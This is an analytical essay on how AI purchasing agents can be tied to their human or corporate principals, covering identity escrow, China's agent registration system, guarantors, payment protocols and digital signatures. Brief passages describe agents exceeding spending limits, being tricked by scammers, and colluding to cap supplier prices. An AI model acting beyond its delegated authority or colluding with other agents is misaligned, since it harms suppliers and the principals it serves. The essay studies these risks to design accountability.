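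### Small purchases, honest buyers and liars

A defender of disclosure might argue that naming the principal could now be useful for much smaller deals, because software can check a name against a credit file or a list of resellers very cheaply. One objection is that people have bought newspapers and sandwiches for cash without giving their names, with little trouble, so it would be strange to require a name just because software placed the order. The defender might reply that shops didn't ask for names partly because checking a customer would have cost more than the sandwich was worth.

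But the risk that the buyer won't follow through matters more than the size of the purchase. A shop that has received $400 for a refrigerator has little reason to investigate the buyer, while a restaurant that takes a free reservation for six on a Saturday night could lose several hundred dollars if nobody comes. The restaurant is trusting someone to turn up, just as the supplier is trusting the pump maker to pay. A rule that required names only when the counterparty takes this kind of risk would cover most of the good examples and exempt the sandwich purchases.

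A broader rule would also mostly harm honest buyers. Suppose the pump maker's agent asks 200 suppliers for a quote and buys from one. If it had to identify the pump maker each time, 199 suppliers that sold it nothing would learn that it was running short of motor controllers, and some might raise their prices. The agent could avoid most of this by giving the name only when it places an order, which is when the supplier's concerns about credit and sanctions become serious. An agent could still waste suppliers' time with sham negotiations, but a supplier can break those off.

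Dishonest buyers can give a false name. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Federal rules on identifying callers did not deter Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible. The Federal Communications Commission later fined him $6 million.

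A naming duty could still make fraud somewhat harder. As long as honest principals may lawfully stay hidden, a supplier learns little when an agent refuses to name its principal. If every honest agent gave a name, a refusal would be a good reason not to ship. A false name would also strengthen the supplier's fraud claim, though the supplier would still have to find the person who lied.

An unverified name can be worse than no name, because a supplier that would refuse credit to an anonymous buyer might give it to a swindler who claimed to be the pump maker. So someone has to check the name before the supplier relies on it. If the checker is trustworthy and keeps a record, the supplier may be able to deal safely without seeing the name.

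## The case for keeping the name private but traceable

When an AI agent buys something, the record of the buyer's name can stay closed unless the buyer fails to pay. The seller can then use the record to find out whom to sue. Supporters of this arrangement think that accountability requires a reliable way to reach the human or firm behind the agent, and that telling every counterparty the name mostly adds cost.

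Identity binding, as Chan and colleagues define it, does not require anyone to publish the name of the human or firm behind an agent. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and, if something went wrong, either reveal it to the counterparty or use it on the counterparty's behalf. Internet service providers already play a similar role. A website receives only the numerical address of a visitor's connection, but the provider knows which customer was using it and can tell investigators in a criminal case.

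Cryptographers call this identity escrow. A third party holds the identity and releases it only under set conditions. As He and colleagues recount, David Chaum argued in 1985 that a payment or messaging system could prevent abuse without identifying everyone who used it, and Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank described identity escrow in 1998.

Binding an agent to its principal could also help a supplier prove that the agent made a contract for that principal, which a name at the bottom of an email cannot do.

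Chan and colleagues do not settle who should be able to ask the intermediary for a name, or on what grounds. Only a legal authority should be able to ask, according to He and colleagues, who have helped build a national system in China on that basis.

### Why a supplier needs attribution

Calling an AI agent "accountable" can mean several things, and He and colleagues distinguish four. The first is that its operator or the public can watch what it does. The second is that it has a public track record that counterparties can consult. The third is that permissions and technical limits prevent it from doing harm. The fourth, which He and colleagues call attribution, is that a legal process can reliably trace a harmful action to a specific person or company.

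He and colleagues argue that only attribution gives a victim a legal remedy. A supplier with a complete record of the emails that ordered the motor controllers can still have nobody to sue. A bad review might help the next supplier, but it will not recover the $40,000. A spending limit of $50,000 would not have stopped the order. But if a court can connect the order to the pump maker, the supplier has someone to sue.

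The argument is persuasive for a supplier that has already shipped, though slightly too strong, because a supplier that had insisted on a guarantee could collect from the guarantor without finding the buyer. It also mostly leaves out the period before shipping, when a supplier would use a name to check the buyer's credit and could avoid needing a remedy by turning down a bad customer.

He and colleagues say the other kinds of accountability complement attribution, but admit that hiding the name weakens them. A platform cannot ban a principal who can register another agent, and a bad reputation stays with the agent the principal has discarded.

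### Registering an agent

The Chinese system divides identifying information between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which oversees the police, can match a reference number to a person's name. The State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under the national economic planning agency, can match that number to an agent. Neither body can link an agent to a name by itself.

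Suppose that a self-employed woman in China repairs pumps and wants her AI agent to buy parts. She would register it as follows:

1. She opens the SIC's application, which sends her to the MPS's online identity service. The service checks who she is, partly by scanning her face.
2. The MPS tells the SIC that she is a real person and gives it a reference number for her, but not her name. The number stays the same whenever she deals with the SIC. Any other organisation that used the service would get a different number for her.
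3. The SIC gives her a digital identifier. She goes through the identity check only once, however many agents she later registers.
4. She installs the SIC's connecting software on her own computer. Her agent has a private key, with which it signs messages, and a matching public key, with which others can check the signatures. She registers the public key with the SIC.
5. The SIC issues a credential stating that a verified principal stands behind the agent. The credential contains neither her name nor the reference number.

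A third body, which runs China's internet domain names, gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address. It holds no information about who the principal is.

When the agent orders motor controllers, it sends the supplier a fresh proof that its credential is valid. The supplier's system checks the proof and keeps it. If the SIC has revoked the credential, the order fails.

The supplier can decide which requests need this proof. It might answer requests for quotes from anyone, since a buyer that only asks for a quote owes it nothing, but demand a proof with each order. He and colleagues call the set of actions that leave such a record the "accountability surface".

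For a company such as the pump maker, the identity check would use a government register of organisations instead of the MPS. He and colleagues concentrate on individuals because companies' identities are mostly public anyway. That is true of a company's existence, but the pump maker wants to hide its shortage of motor controllers, which no public register would reveal.

The MPS's identity service is older than the agent system. 公安部's *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), which took effect on 15 July 2025, lets people register with online services using a code of letters and digits that does not show their identity. According to Wang's *New measure to ensure online safety* (2025), the government wanted to support the digital economy and protect personal information.

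Registering an agent is voluntary, although a supplier can refuse to deal with one that has no credential. He et al. write that "a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it." This cannot be right as a general rule of contract law. Under the UNCITRAL model law, for example, an order is attributed to whoever uses the software to place it, so a user who had not registered the agent would still have to pay.

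### Tracing an unpaid order

If the pump repairer does not pay, the supplier cannot look her up. It has to take its record of the order to a court or the police and persuade them to start a trace.

The legal authority first orders the SIC to hand over the agent's reference number, then orders the MPS to say whose number it is. Only the legal authority can link the agent to the name, because the SIC does not learn the name and the MPS does not learn which agent the case concerns.

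The trace leads to whoever registered the agent, and that person may be a paid stand-in for the real buyer. It also cannot always show which piece of software acted. If the repairer's agent creates helpers that share its key, their signatures look identical to its own. This is a problem for an engineer investigating a fault, but not for the supplier, because the repairer owes the money whether the agent or a helper placed the order.

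The system would work less well when one buyer has several agents. If one person registered ten agents and each ordered $40,000 of parts on credit, the supplier would see ten valid credentials and might not realise that it was lending to a single buyer, even though the SIC could tell that the agents belonged together.

Identity escrow could instead give each supplier its own permanent number for each buyer, much as the SIC already gets a number for each person that no other organisation shares. The supplier could then add up what a buyer owed without learning the buyer's name. Two suppliers could not use these numbers to match their records, because each would have a different number for the same buyer.

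### What is known about the Chinese system

The description above comes from people with a stake in the system. Yifan He, the paper's first author, founded and runs Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. The other authors work for government bodies involved in the system. They disclose all this and are unusually frank about the system's weaknesses, but outsiders cannot check how it works.

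He and colleagues wrote in July 2026, before the system opened to the public, so they had no data on its use. They planned to launch it in the third quarter of that year, and it is unclear whether they did. They have promised to report the number of traces, at least as a rough range if the government allows it. They note that a low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the system deters misuse or only that few people have registered.

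China has other identity schemes for agents. In July, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026), from the business news site 每经网, reported that more than 2,000 agents in important industries had received identity codes under new national standards. Each code is unique and traceable, but the report does not mention dividing knowledge between two agencies or explain who can find the principal. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has opened a separate agent identity network, according to 证券时报's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*. Neither report shows that the system built by He and colleagues is in use.

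### What it costs to give a name

A system that keeps names private but traceable is worthwhile only if disclosing a name does some harm. For a business, the most likely harm is that a supplier may charge more once it knows who is buying. A competitor that hears about a pump maker's order can also guess how many pumps that firm plans to build.

Individuals have more to lose. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, imagines a person who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That request reveals much more about the person than a list of the airline websites they had visited would.

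Hiding the traveller's name solves part of this problem. If the agent reveals the most the traveller will pay, the airline can charge that much without knowing who the traveller is, so the agent has to keep that limit to itself. But the name lets somebody combine the flight with the traveller's other purchases, or tell the employer about the interview. Flanagan is especially worried about identifiers that let different services link a person's activities, which can happen even if none of the services starts with a name.

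Chan and colleagues mention the risk that someone will publish a person's private details online, and warn that people may be less willing to report wrongdoing or express unusual ideas if they cannot be anonymous. A naming rule could be dangerous for a woman hiding from a violent former partner. If her agent had to give her name to every landlord it contacted about a flat, any of them could tell him where she was looking.

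These harms are plausible, but the case for them rests mostly on argument. Flanagan describes hypothetical situations and gives no figures, Chan and colleagues rely on older work about anonymity on the internet, and He and colleagues cite research on how online platforms exploit information about their users, not measurements of what happens when an agent names its principal. The evidence on price is no better, since nobody knows how much Harvard saved by buying land in secret. A naming rule could reasonably exempt a woman in hiding without waiting for a study, but it is harder to say how much an ordinary buyer would lose under the rule.

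Flanagan also points out that an agent can prove it is authorised to act without revealing who authorised it, for example with a certified spending limit. This would protect the supplier from a dispute about the agent's powers, but not from a buyer that authorises the purchase and then refuses to pay.

An agent's activity may reveal whom it works for even if the identity system works perfectly. He et al. give the examples of an agent that books appointments for one household and an agent that trades one firm's stock of goods. In their system, each agent has the same public address wherever it goes. If 200 suppliers received requests for motor controllers from that address, they could compare them and work out that one buyer was in a hurry. Once the agent asks for delivery to the pump maker's factory, the supplier can tell who the buyer is. Escrow is therefore most useful while a buyer is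 still asking for quotes, or when it is buying something that needs no delivery.

### How stock markets hide traders

Stock markets show that a large market can work when traders don't know each other's names. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell several million shares. If other traders knew this, they could sell first, and the fund would get a lower price. So the fund sells through a broker, usually in smaller pieces, and buyers on the exchange generally don't learn who is selling. The broker knows, because it had to identify the fund before opening an account.

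Regulators can also find out who is behind a trade. EU rules that took effect in January 2018 required investment firms to report their trades to a national regulator by the end of the next working day. The reports had to identify the client and the person or algorithm at the firm that had made the investment decision. A regulator could therefore investigate a suspicious series of trades even if the firm had not named its client to the other side.

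The United States took longer to build a comparable system. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes, and regulators needed months to reconstruct what had happened. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the exchanges to create the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders and trades meant to let regulators connect an order to a customer.

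Critics worried about putting so much personal information in one place. In February 2025 the Commission allowed brokers to stop sending the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers to the central record. Regulators could still follow a customer's trades using a coded identifier and then ask the broker for the name. This is close to Chan and colleagues' suggestion that an intermediary could hold the identity.

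The precedent is of limited help to the supplier. A share trader rarely has to worry that an unknown buyer won't pay, because a clearing house stands between them, but the supplier of the motor controllers has agreed to wait thirty days for its money with no such intermediary. Regulators also collect trading records mainly to catch fraud and manipulation, and do not give out names so that one trader can collect a debt from another.

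Stock markets suggest that a market can be trustworthy even if participants don't all know who the others are. But they rely on brokers that check their customers and on public officials with the time and legal power to investigate. A market for motor controllers would need similar safeguards before its suppliers could trade without knowing their counterparties' names.

### A government that can demand both halves

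The MPS and the SIC belong to the same state, and He et al. concede that an authority with power over both can identify anyone who has registered an agent. Officials are supposed to have a valid legal order, but the software would not prevent them from identifying someone without one.

Abuse could be hard to detect. Each agency may keep a log of its own part in a trace, but nobody can currently combine the logs to see the whole trace. Anyone who could would also be able to connect agents to names, which the system exists to prevent. The person the authorities identify is not notified either.

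The division may protect people even less in a police investigation. The MPS oversees the police and already holds the names, so an investigator would need to obtain only the SIC's half. An investigator could also start with a journalist's name, get the reference number from the MPS, and use it to get a list from the SIC of every agent the journalist had registered. The investigator could then ask online services which of those agents had contacted them, and when.

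He and colleagues acknowledge that the SIC can also revoke the credentials of all of a person's agents, at the request of certain government agencies, without learning who the person is. They have not settled which agencies can make this request or how the person could appeal. If most shops and banks required a credential, losing it could shut someone out of much of the economy.

Critics had already attacked the identity service the system depends on. CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) warned that a draft of the rules would restrict free expression and make human rights defenders' work harder. When the service began in July 2025, activists still objected that it increased government control, according to Lemos's *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (2025). Their objections were to identity checks on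 people, but the same checks would now connect people to their agents.

He et al. propose choosing between systems by asking whom the principal has more reason to fear. A principal who mainly fears companies is better off if the state holds the name, while one who mainly fears the state should hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal each time, as the EU's digital identity wallets are meant to allow. But a buyer who controls the name can refuse to reveal it to a supplier they have failed to pay.

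Cryptography can split the ability to recover a name among, say, five organisations, so that at least three have to cooperate. Two officials who signed improper orders could not then trace anyone by themselves. He and colleagues agree that this would prevent abuse better than their own design, but object that it would be difficult to run across a whole country, that legitimate traces would fail if too few organisations were available, and that the state would probably appoint all five. The last objection is much weaker in countries with independent courts, which could give one share to a court and another to a privacy regulator.

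He and colleagues conclude that their design is defensible "exactly where the tracing authority is credibly constrained, and nowhere else." They decline to say whether China meets this condition.

### Thieves and new uses for old records

Any collection of names and purchases will attract thieves. The Chinese design is safer than a single database because the SIC holds the list of agents and the MPS holds the names, so stealing one set of records wouldn't reveal who is behind which agent. If the pump maker's procurement service held the escrow by itself, one breach could expose every customer along with everything its agents had bought.

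Security researchers raised a broader objection in 1997 and 2015 reports on government access to encrypted messages. They argued that such access creates an attractive target, makes systems more complicated and sets a precedent that other governments will follow. He and colleagues think that dividing the records addresses the danger of a single target, but they claim only a partial answer on complexity and none on precedent.

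Officials may also find new uses for a tracing system once it exists. He and colleagues worry that a power meant for serious crime could spread to minor infractions, civil disputes and routine surveillance. They recommend an independent oversight body, regular reviews, expiry dates for tracing powers and public statistics on traces.

But an unpaid bill is a civil dispute. He and his colleagues include breach of contract among the wrongs for which victims need attribution, but they also cite civil disputes as an example of tracing that has spread too far. If the authorities trace only serious criminals, the supplier will not get the pump repairer's name. If they trace everyone who misses a payment, tracing will be routine. A system meant to replace disclosure to the supplier has to give the supplier some way to get the name, so its designers cannot entirely avoid the second risk.

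### Buyers abroad and small debts

Tracing is harder when the buyer is in another country. An American supplier owed money by the pump repairer would need help from a Chinese authority, which has no general reason to act on an American court's order. The request might have to pass through several offices in both countries before it reached the SIC. He et al. note that countries have no agreements to recognise each other's agent identities. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports no international consensus on how to manage these identities.

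He and colleagues think that a country with strong legal protections should refuse tracing requests from a country without them, unless the request goes through an equally fair process. They predict that trade between agents will therefore split between countries with these protections and countries without them. Suppliers might refuse credit to foreign agents whose principals they cannot trace. A buyer could get around this by giving its name or paying in advance, so some cross-border buyers would disclose their identities even if no law required it.

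Small debts raise a similar problem at home. If a trace costs $2,000 in legal fees, a supplier will not pursue an unpaid order for $400. A swindler could exploit this by taking $400 from each of a thousand suppliers. The police might investigate if all the suppliers complained and someone noticed that the same agent was responsible, but each supplier would probably write off the loss.

He and colleagues accept that victims cannot discover the principal for themselves. They argue that privacy requires this, because if victims could look up names, so could shops and data brokers. They write that readers who think privacy does not justify this limit on victims should reject their model.

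The name could be released through a procedure that falls between a lookup service and a full court case. The supplier would send the escrow holder its signed record of the order and evidence that it delivered the goods. The escrow holder would forward the claim to the buyer, who would have fourteen days to pay or dispute it. If the buyer did neither, the supplier would get the name. Buyers who paid their bills would stay private, and a supplier owed $400 could afford to use the procedure. It resembles the rule in the European Principles that binds an agent who will not name its principal within a reasonable time, except that here a buyer who ignores the claim loses its anonymity.

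This procedure would need safeguards. A stalker might sell something trivial to the woman in hiding and then invent an unpaid bill to learn her name. She would therefore need an easy way to dispute the claim, and a human should decide disputed cases before anyone releases a name. Requiring a signed order would at least keep out people who had never dealt with her agent. The Chinese system could not adopt the procedure without significant changes, because neither the SIC nor the MPS can connect an order to a person it could ask to pay.

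## The case for a guarantor in place of a name

A supplier that is sure of being paid has little reason to trace whoever is behind the agent. If a bank has promised to pay the $40,000 for the motor controllers, the supplier can collect from the bank, which takes on the risk that the pump maker can't pay. Such a guarantor does for the supplier what Booth did for Barber, because it has assets, a court can reach it, and the supplier knows who it is before shipping.

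A guarantor can even make deals possible that Booth could not. In Rasmusen's example, the seller asked $101 for goods worth $94.50 on average because the agent might default, and the solvent principal would not buy at that price. Suppose a bank knows the principal and guarantees the price for a $1 fee. The seller can now accept $92, the principal pays $93 in all, and the sale goes ahead without the seller learning the principal's name.

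The bank does have to learn who the principal is. It can charge as little as $1 only because it has checked the principal and expects the principal to repay any claim. Unless the principal hands over the full sum in advance, a guarantee just moves the job of identifying the principal from the seller to the guarantor.

### What online shops already have

Desai and Riedl think online commerce already provides much of this reassurance. Strangers have long traded across oceans using letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay an exporter once it receives the right shipping documents. Financing such a deal takes at least nine steps, any of which can go wrong, but the system supports an enormous amount of trade. Card companies and online marketplaces provide similar reassurance for much smaller purchases.

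In the main example, Marla asks an AI agent to buy the best phonograph for under $500. It finds one for $399, and she approves it. The agent then places the order through the shop's application programming interface (API), which specifies what another program must send to get a response. This API requires Marla's card details and credentials, and passes them to her bank. If the bank declines the payment, the order fails.

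The same check can stop a much worse mistake. Marla later asks a different agent for books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy one for $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been pushing up each other's prices. This happened to a book about flies on Amazon, though nobody's agent bought it. Marla's card company refuses the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. However, a credit limit would not have stopped an agent from paying $900 for a $60 book.

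Desai and Riedl also argue that software can disclose information more reliably than a person. A human broker can accept liability and keep quiet about the client, as Booth did, but a program that leaves out a required field cannot complete the order. If the shop wants proof that a bank will pay, or wants the buyer's name, it can make that a required field.

This argument is good for shops with APIs and card payments. It is weaker for the supplier of the motor controllers, which shipped them on credit before any bank had approved a payment. Even in an online shop, the required field is useful only because the bank checks what the agent enters.

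### From permission to payment

Card payments were designed for people who click "buy" themselves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, adds a way to prove what a person has allowed an AI agent to buy. Suppose a pump repairer wants a spare motor controller as soon as the price falls below $400, and does not want to watch for it herself. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

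1. Her agent drafts two permissions, which AP2 calls mandates. One covers what the agent may buy and the other covers payment. They set limits, such as one controller of a particular model for no more than $400, and should expire as soon as is practical.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no AI model involved, shows her the limits, and she signs them digitally. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
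3. The agent finds a controller for $380. The shop signs a record of the order, and the agent signs a final version of each mandate that applies only to that order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds her card details, such as a digital wallet. The company checks the mandate against her limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The agent gives the shop this credential and the purchase mandate. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed and that it falls within her limits.
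6. The shop's payment processor checks that the credential is valid for this order and requests the payment. If her card issuer approves, the shop can ship.

The checks must run on ordinary code because AP2 treats the shopping agent as "a potential attacker". An agent that has misread its instructions, or that a scammer has tricked, should not be able to bypass the checks through persuasion.

The shop may not need the repairer's name. Her agent must show each party only the limits that party needs to check. In an earlier version of AP2, a sample order for $120 running shoes requests a shipping address but not the payer's name, email address or phone number. But the same document lists verifiable identities among a mandate's contents, so AP2 allows a shop to deal with an unnamed buyer but does not promise the buyer anonymity.

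AP2 also gives the shop evidence, not a promise of payment. The card issuer pays under the card network's rules. AP2 is not a finished industry standard either. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure logins, announced that Google had contributed AP2 to its work on agent payments. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the responsible group, which will evaluate AP2 and develop it further, according to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*.

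### When the agent buys the wrong thing

A shop can still lose the money after the card issuer approves a payment, because the issuer may reverse the payment if the customer disputes the purchase. Desai and Riedl count these reversals, called chargebacks, among the existing protections, and chargebacks do protect Marla. But for a shop that has already sent her the phonograph, a chargeback is the kind of loss it wanted a guarantor to cover.

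Signed mandates give the shop a better chance of winning the dispute. The earlier version of AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes when the customer wanted red. If the customer approved the final order, her signature proves that she did. If the agent bought the shoes by itself, her signed instructions show that the agent made a mistake, but not whether she, the shop, the card issuer or the agent's developer should pay for it. AP2 leaves that to each payment network, saying only that the loss should usually fall on the customer, the shop or the card issuer.

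The networks have not fully answered the question. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April 2026. The law firm FBT Gibbons says that Visa's rules now require identity checks for these transactions, but that no network has a category for a purchase an agent makes days after the customer's instruction. Existing rules are written for payments the customer takes part in, or for charges by a merchant the customer already has an arrangement with, so they do not fit an agent that chooses a new shop while its user is asleep.

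A newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish reports that Visa's rules hold cardholders responsible for an agent's purchases as though they had made them. If so, the customer bears the loss from a bad purchase and the shop is fairly safe. TinyFish gives the example of an agent that books a flight within budget and on the right route, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveller must clear customs and recheck bags. The ticket is useless, though the agent broke none of its instructions. Visa has written that purchases without a human present still need new "liability frameworks". Reshmi Suresh, who leads work on agent purchases at the payment processor Worldpay, also considers the division of liability between merchant, issuer and agent platform largely unresolved outside straightforward fraud.

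American Express has made the clearest offer to cover an agent's mistakes. It announced the plan on 14 April 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. Under the outline terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the company would protect holders of its US credit cards when a registered agent departs from instructions that the customer had confirmed and the agent had passed on. The customer would have to try returning the goods first. Claims might fail if the instructions were subjective, and the company gives "best" as an example of a subjective word. Marla's claim might therefore fail, because she asked for the best possible phonograph.

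Others want the agent's provider to pay. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an enforcement attorney from New York told a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That liability would give providers a reason to build more careful agents. The shop mainly needs a rule that lets it keep the money when an order is within the limits the customer signed. The customer, issuer and provider can then argue over who bears the loss.

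### How a clearing house replaces the other side

Financial markets have a stronger kind of guarantor. Suppose one trader agrees to sell another a load of copper in three months for $40,000. A clearing house replaces this contract with two, buying the copper from the seller and selling it to the buyer. If one trader goes bankrupt, the clearing house must still honor its contract with the other, so neither needs to know the other's identity.

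The clearing house can afford this because it collects money before anything goes wrong. It might take a deposit of $4,000 from each trader. If the market price of the copper then falls to $38,500, the buyer must pay $1,500 that day, which the clearing house passes to the seller. A buyer that fails to pay loses its position, and the clearing house uses the deposit to cover any further loss while it finds a replacement. If the deposit runs out, the clearing house can draw on its own capital and on a fund that all its members pay into.

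This system has survived severe tests. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the London clearing house LCH took charge of interest-rate contracts with a face value of about $9 trillion and closed them out using only part of Lehman's deposit. A much smaller failure went worse in 2018, when the Norwegian electricity trader Einar Aas lost more than his deposit at Nasdaq Clearing and the other members' fund had to cover €107 million.

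Clearing houses admit members only after examining their finances, and the members check their own clients. Clearing houses also need a reliable market price, such as the price of copper, to work out each day's payments. A pallet of motor controllers has no such price, so a supplier filling a one-off order for them on thirty days' credit would do better with a bank's promise to pay.

### Deposits, bonds and insurance

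Many AI agents make commitments without paying anyone. A restaurant that takes free bookings could instead ask for a deposit of $50 a head and keep it if nobody came. A reseller holding a hundred tables for six would then have $30,000 at risk, while a couple who come every month would get their money back. The restaurant would not need to know which of them was booking. But a deposit also puts some risk on diners, who have to trust the restaurant to return it.

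With a bond, a bank or an insurer promises to pay, up to a fixed sum, people whom the agent's principal or operator harms. It then recovers the money from that principal or operator. California requires most car dealers to post a $50,000 bond. A procurement service could post one for its purchasing agents, and suppliers could check the bond instead of investigating each customer.

Suppliers who accept a bond in place of a buyer's name would have to check how much of the bond was still available. If ten suppliers each ship $40,000 of motor controllers to a pump maker in reliance on the same $50,000 bond, and the pump maker doesn't pay, each supplier will recover only $5,000 from the bond. Card issuers avoid this problem by reducing a customer's available credit whenever they approve a purchase. A bond issuer could similarly reserve part of the bond for each order, although the pump maker would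 then need a $400,000 bond to place all ten orders at once.

Insurance is cheaper than setting aside the full amount because most policyholders never make a claim. The supplier could insure itself against customers who do not pay, but credit insurers usually set a limit for each named customer, so the supplier would still need to know the customer's name. The procurement service could buy liability insurance instead. That would help with an accident, but such policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing and may not cover an ordinary unpaid bill.

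Somebody also has to decide whether a claim is valid. Card networks have rules and staff for this. A restaurant can easily show that nobody sat at a table, but a supplier and a pump maker might argue for months about whether the motor controllers were defective. A dishonest supplier can collect for goods it never sent if the guarantor pays on demand, but if the guarantor waits for a court judgment, a supplier may wait years for money it expected in thirty days.

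### Harms without a payment

Suppose an AI agent posts on a trade forum that a rival's pumps catch fire. The rival loses customers, but it never agreed to deal with the agent, so it had no chance to ask for a deposit. People whom an agent hacks or threatens by phone are in the same position. These victims need to find the person responsible, or at least somebody who can make the agent stop.

Desai and Riedl reply that agents usually act through services that require an account. A company that places phone calls for other people's software, for example, will want to know its customers so that it can trace abuse. They accept that a determined user can create false accounts or hijack real ones. They also note that malicious users started all the malicious behaviour in the case studies of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. Such users are unlikely to buy a bond voluntarily.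 A law could require a bond for every agent that posts or calls, but a bond large enough to cover a serious defamation claim would exclude many honest users, and dishonest users could still run agents without one.

Losses can also exceed the guarantee. If the supplier lets a buyer's agent into its stock system and the agent wipes out a month of orders, the supplier might lose $300,000. With a $50,000 bond, it would still need someone to sue for the other $250,000. The bond could require its issuer to reveal the principal once a proven loss exceeds the limit. This would combine the guarantee with identity escrow, but it would work only if the issuer had already checked the principal's name.

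A supplier can be paid in full and still suffer a loss. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the possibility that different buyers' purchasing agents could agree to cap what they pay suppliers. A guarantor of the contract price would owe nothing, because the buyers had paid it. To recover its loss, the supplier would have to find out which buyers had taken part.

Payment also does not settle an objection to dealing with a particular person. The theatre had already sold the ticket when it turned Said away. A bank's promise to pay does not make it legal to sell to someone on a sanctions list, even if the supplier relied on the bank to check the name.

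## How identity schemes tie an agent to its principal

Whoever holds the principal's name, whether a supplier, an escrow holder or a guarantor, needs a way to connect an order to the human or firm that will answer for it. A typed name at the bottom of an email is easy to fake. Engineers would use a digital signature instead, which is much harder to forge but proves less than people tend to assume.

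### Signatures and credentials

A digital signature depends on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest methods, the pump maker's private key might be 7 and its public key the pair 3 and 33. To sign the number 4, its computer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The supplier receives the message 4 and the signature 16. It raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If somebody had changed the message to 5 on the way, the check would have failed.

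Anyone can break this toy example by factoring 33 into 3 times 11 and using those factors to work out the private key. Real RSA keys commonly use numbers of more than 600 digits, which should be impractical to factor. Computers also reduce a purchase order to a hash, a short number that works like a fingerprint, and sign the hash instead of the whole order. Changing one digit of the price gives a different hash.

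A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed this exact order, but not who that person is. Anyone can generate a pair of keys and claim they belong to the pump maker. The supplier therefore needs a credential, a signed statement from an issuer it trusts, such as "this public key belongs to the pump maker". As with TRUSTe's website certificates, the credential's reliability depends on the issuer's checks.

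### One order in four links

A complete scheme would handle the $40,000 order for motor controllers like this:

1. A bank checks that the pump maker exists and that the person applying may act for it. The bank then issues a credential for the pump maker's public key.
2. The pump maker signs a delegation. It states that the agent with a certain public key may buy motor controllers for up to $50,000 until the end of the month.
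3. The agent signs the order, including the supplier's name, the goods, the price and a number that it will never use again.
4. The supplier checks the signatures on the credential, the delegation and the order. It also checks that the order is within the limit, that nothing has expired, that nobody has revoked the credential or the delegation, and that the order is not a copy of an earlier one.

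The supplier must make these checks when the order arrives, because the agent's authority may have changed during the negotiation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute give an example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written for the Australian government. A company lets its agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that takes several days. The agent looked up its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

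The bank could also act as an escrow holder, by putting a reference number in the credential in place of the pump maker's name.

### What the main designs prove

Most schemes cover only some of these links. Web Bot Auth, which lets a website recognise automated visitors, mainly covers the third. Meunier and Major (2026) set out the current draft in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. They work for Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, and for Google.

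Suppose the procurement service uses this scheme for its agents. It publishes its public keys at a web address it controls, and each agent signs its requests and includes that address in them. The supplier's server fetches the keys and checks the signature. The two companies don't need to arrange anything beforehand, and the server can recognise the same address on later visits.

The supplier still learns nothing about the pump maker. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Their draft does not cover delegation or authenticate human users. They also warn against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could use the key to track that person.

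The signature might not prove what the agent ordered. The draft requires it to cover the address of the supplier's site, but not the body of the request, where an order form would normally put the quantity and price. Someone who obtained a signed request could attach its signature to a different order to the same supplier until the signature expired. The draft recommends an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. An agent can prevent this reuse by also signing a hash of the body, and it should do so for a $40,000 order.

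The sender may not be an AI agent, since an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes adding a line to each request that declares whom the agent represents, though its example gives the user as "anonymous". The paper also proposes that agents sign these lines to prevent impersonation. A swindler could still sign a false name, so someone would have to verify the user.

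OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow or refuse an app access to your calendar, deals with the second link. If you allow access, the app gets a token, a string of characters that it presents instead of your password. The token can limit the app to certain actions and expire after an hour. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), by South and colleagues, treats an AI agent as basically another app, so that developers can build on years of experience with OAuth. Another 2025 proposal led by Tobin South would extend OAuth with linked tokens that identify the user and the agent and record what the user has delegated.

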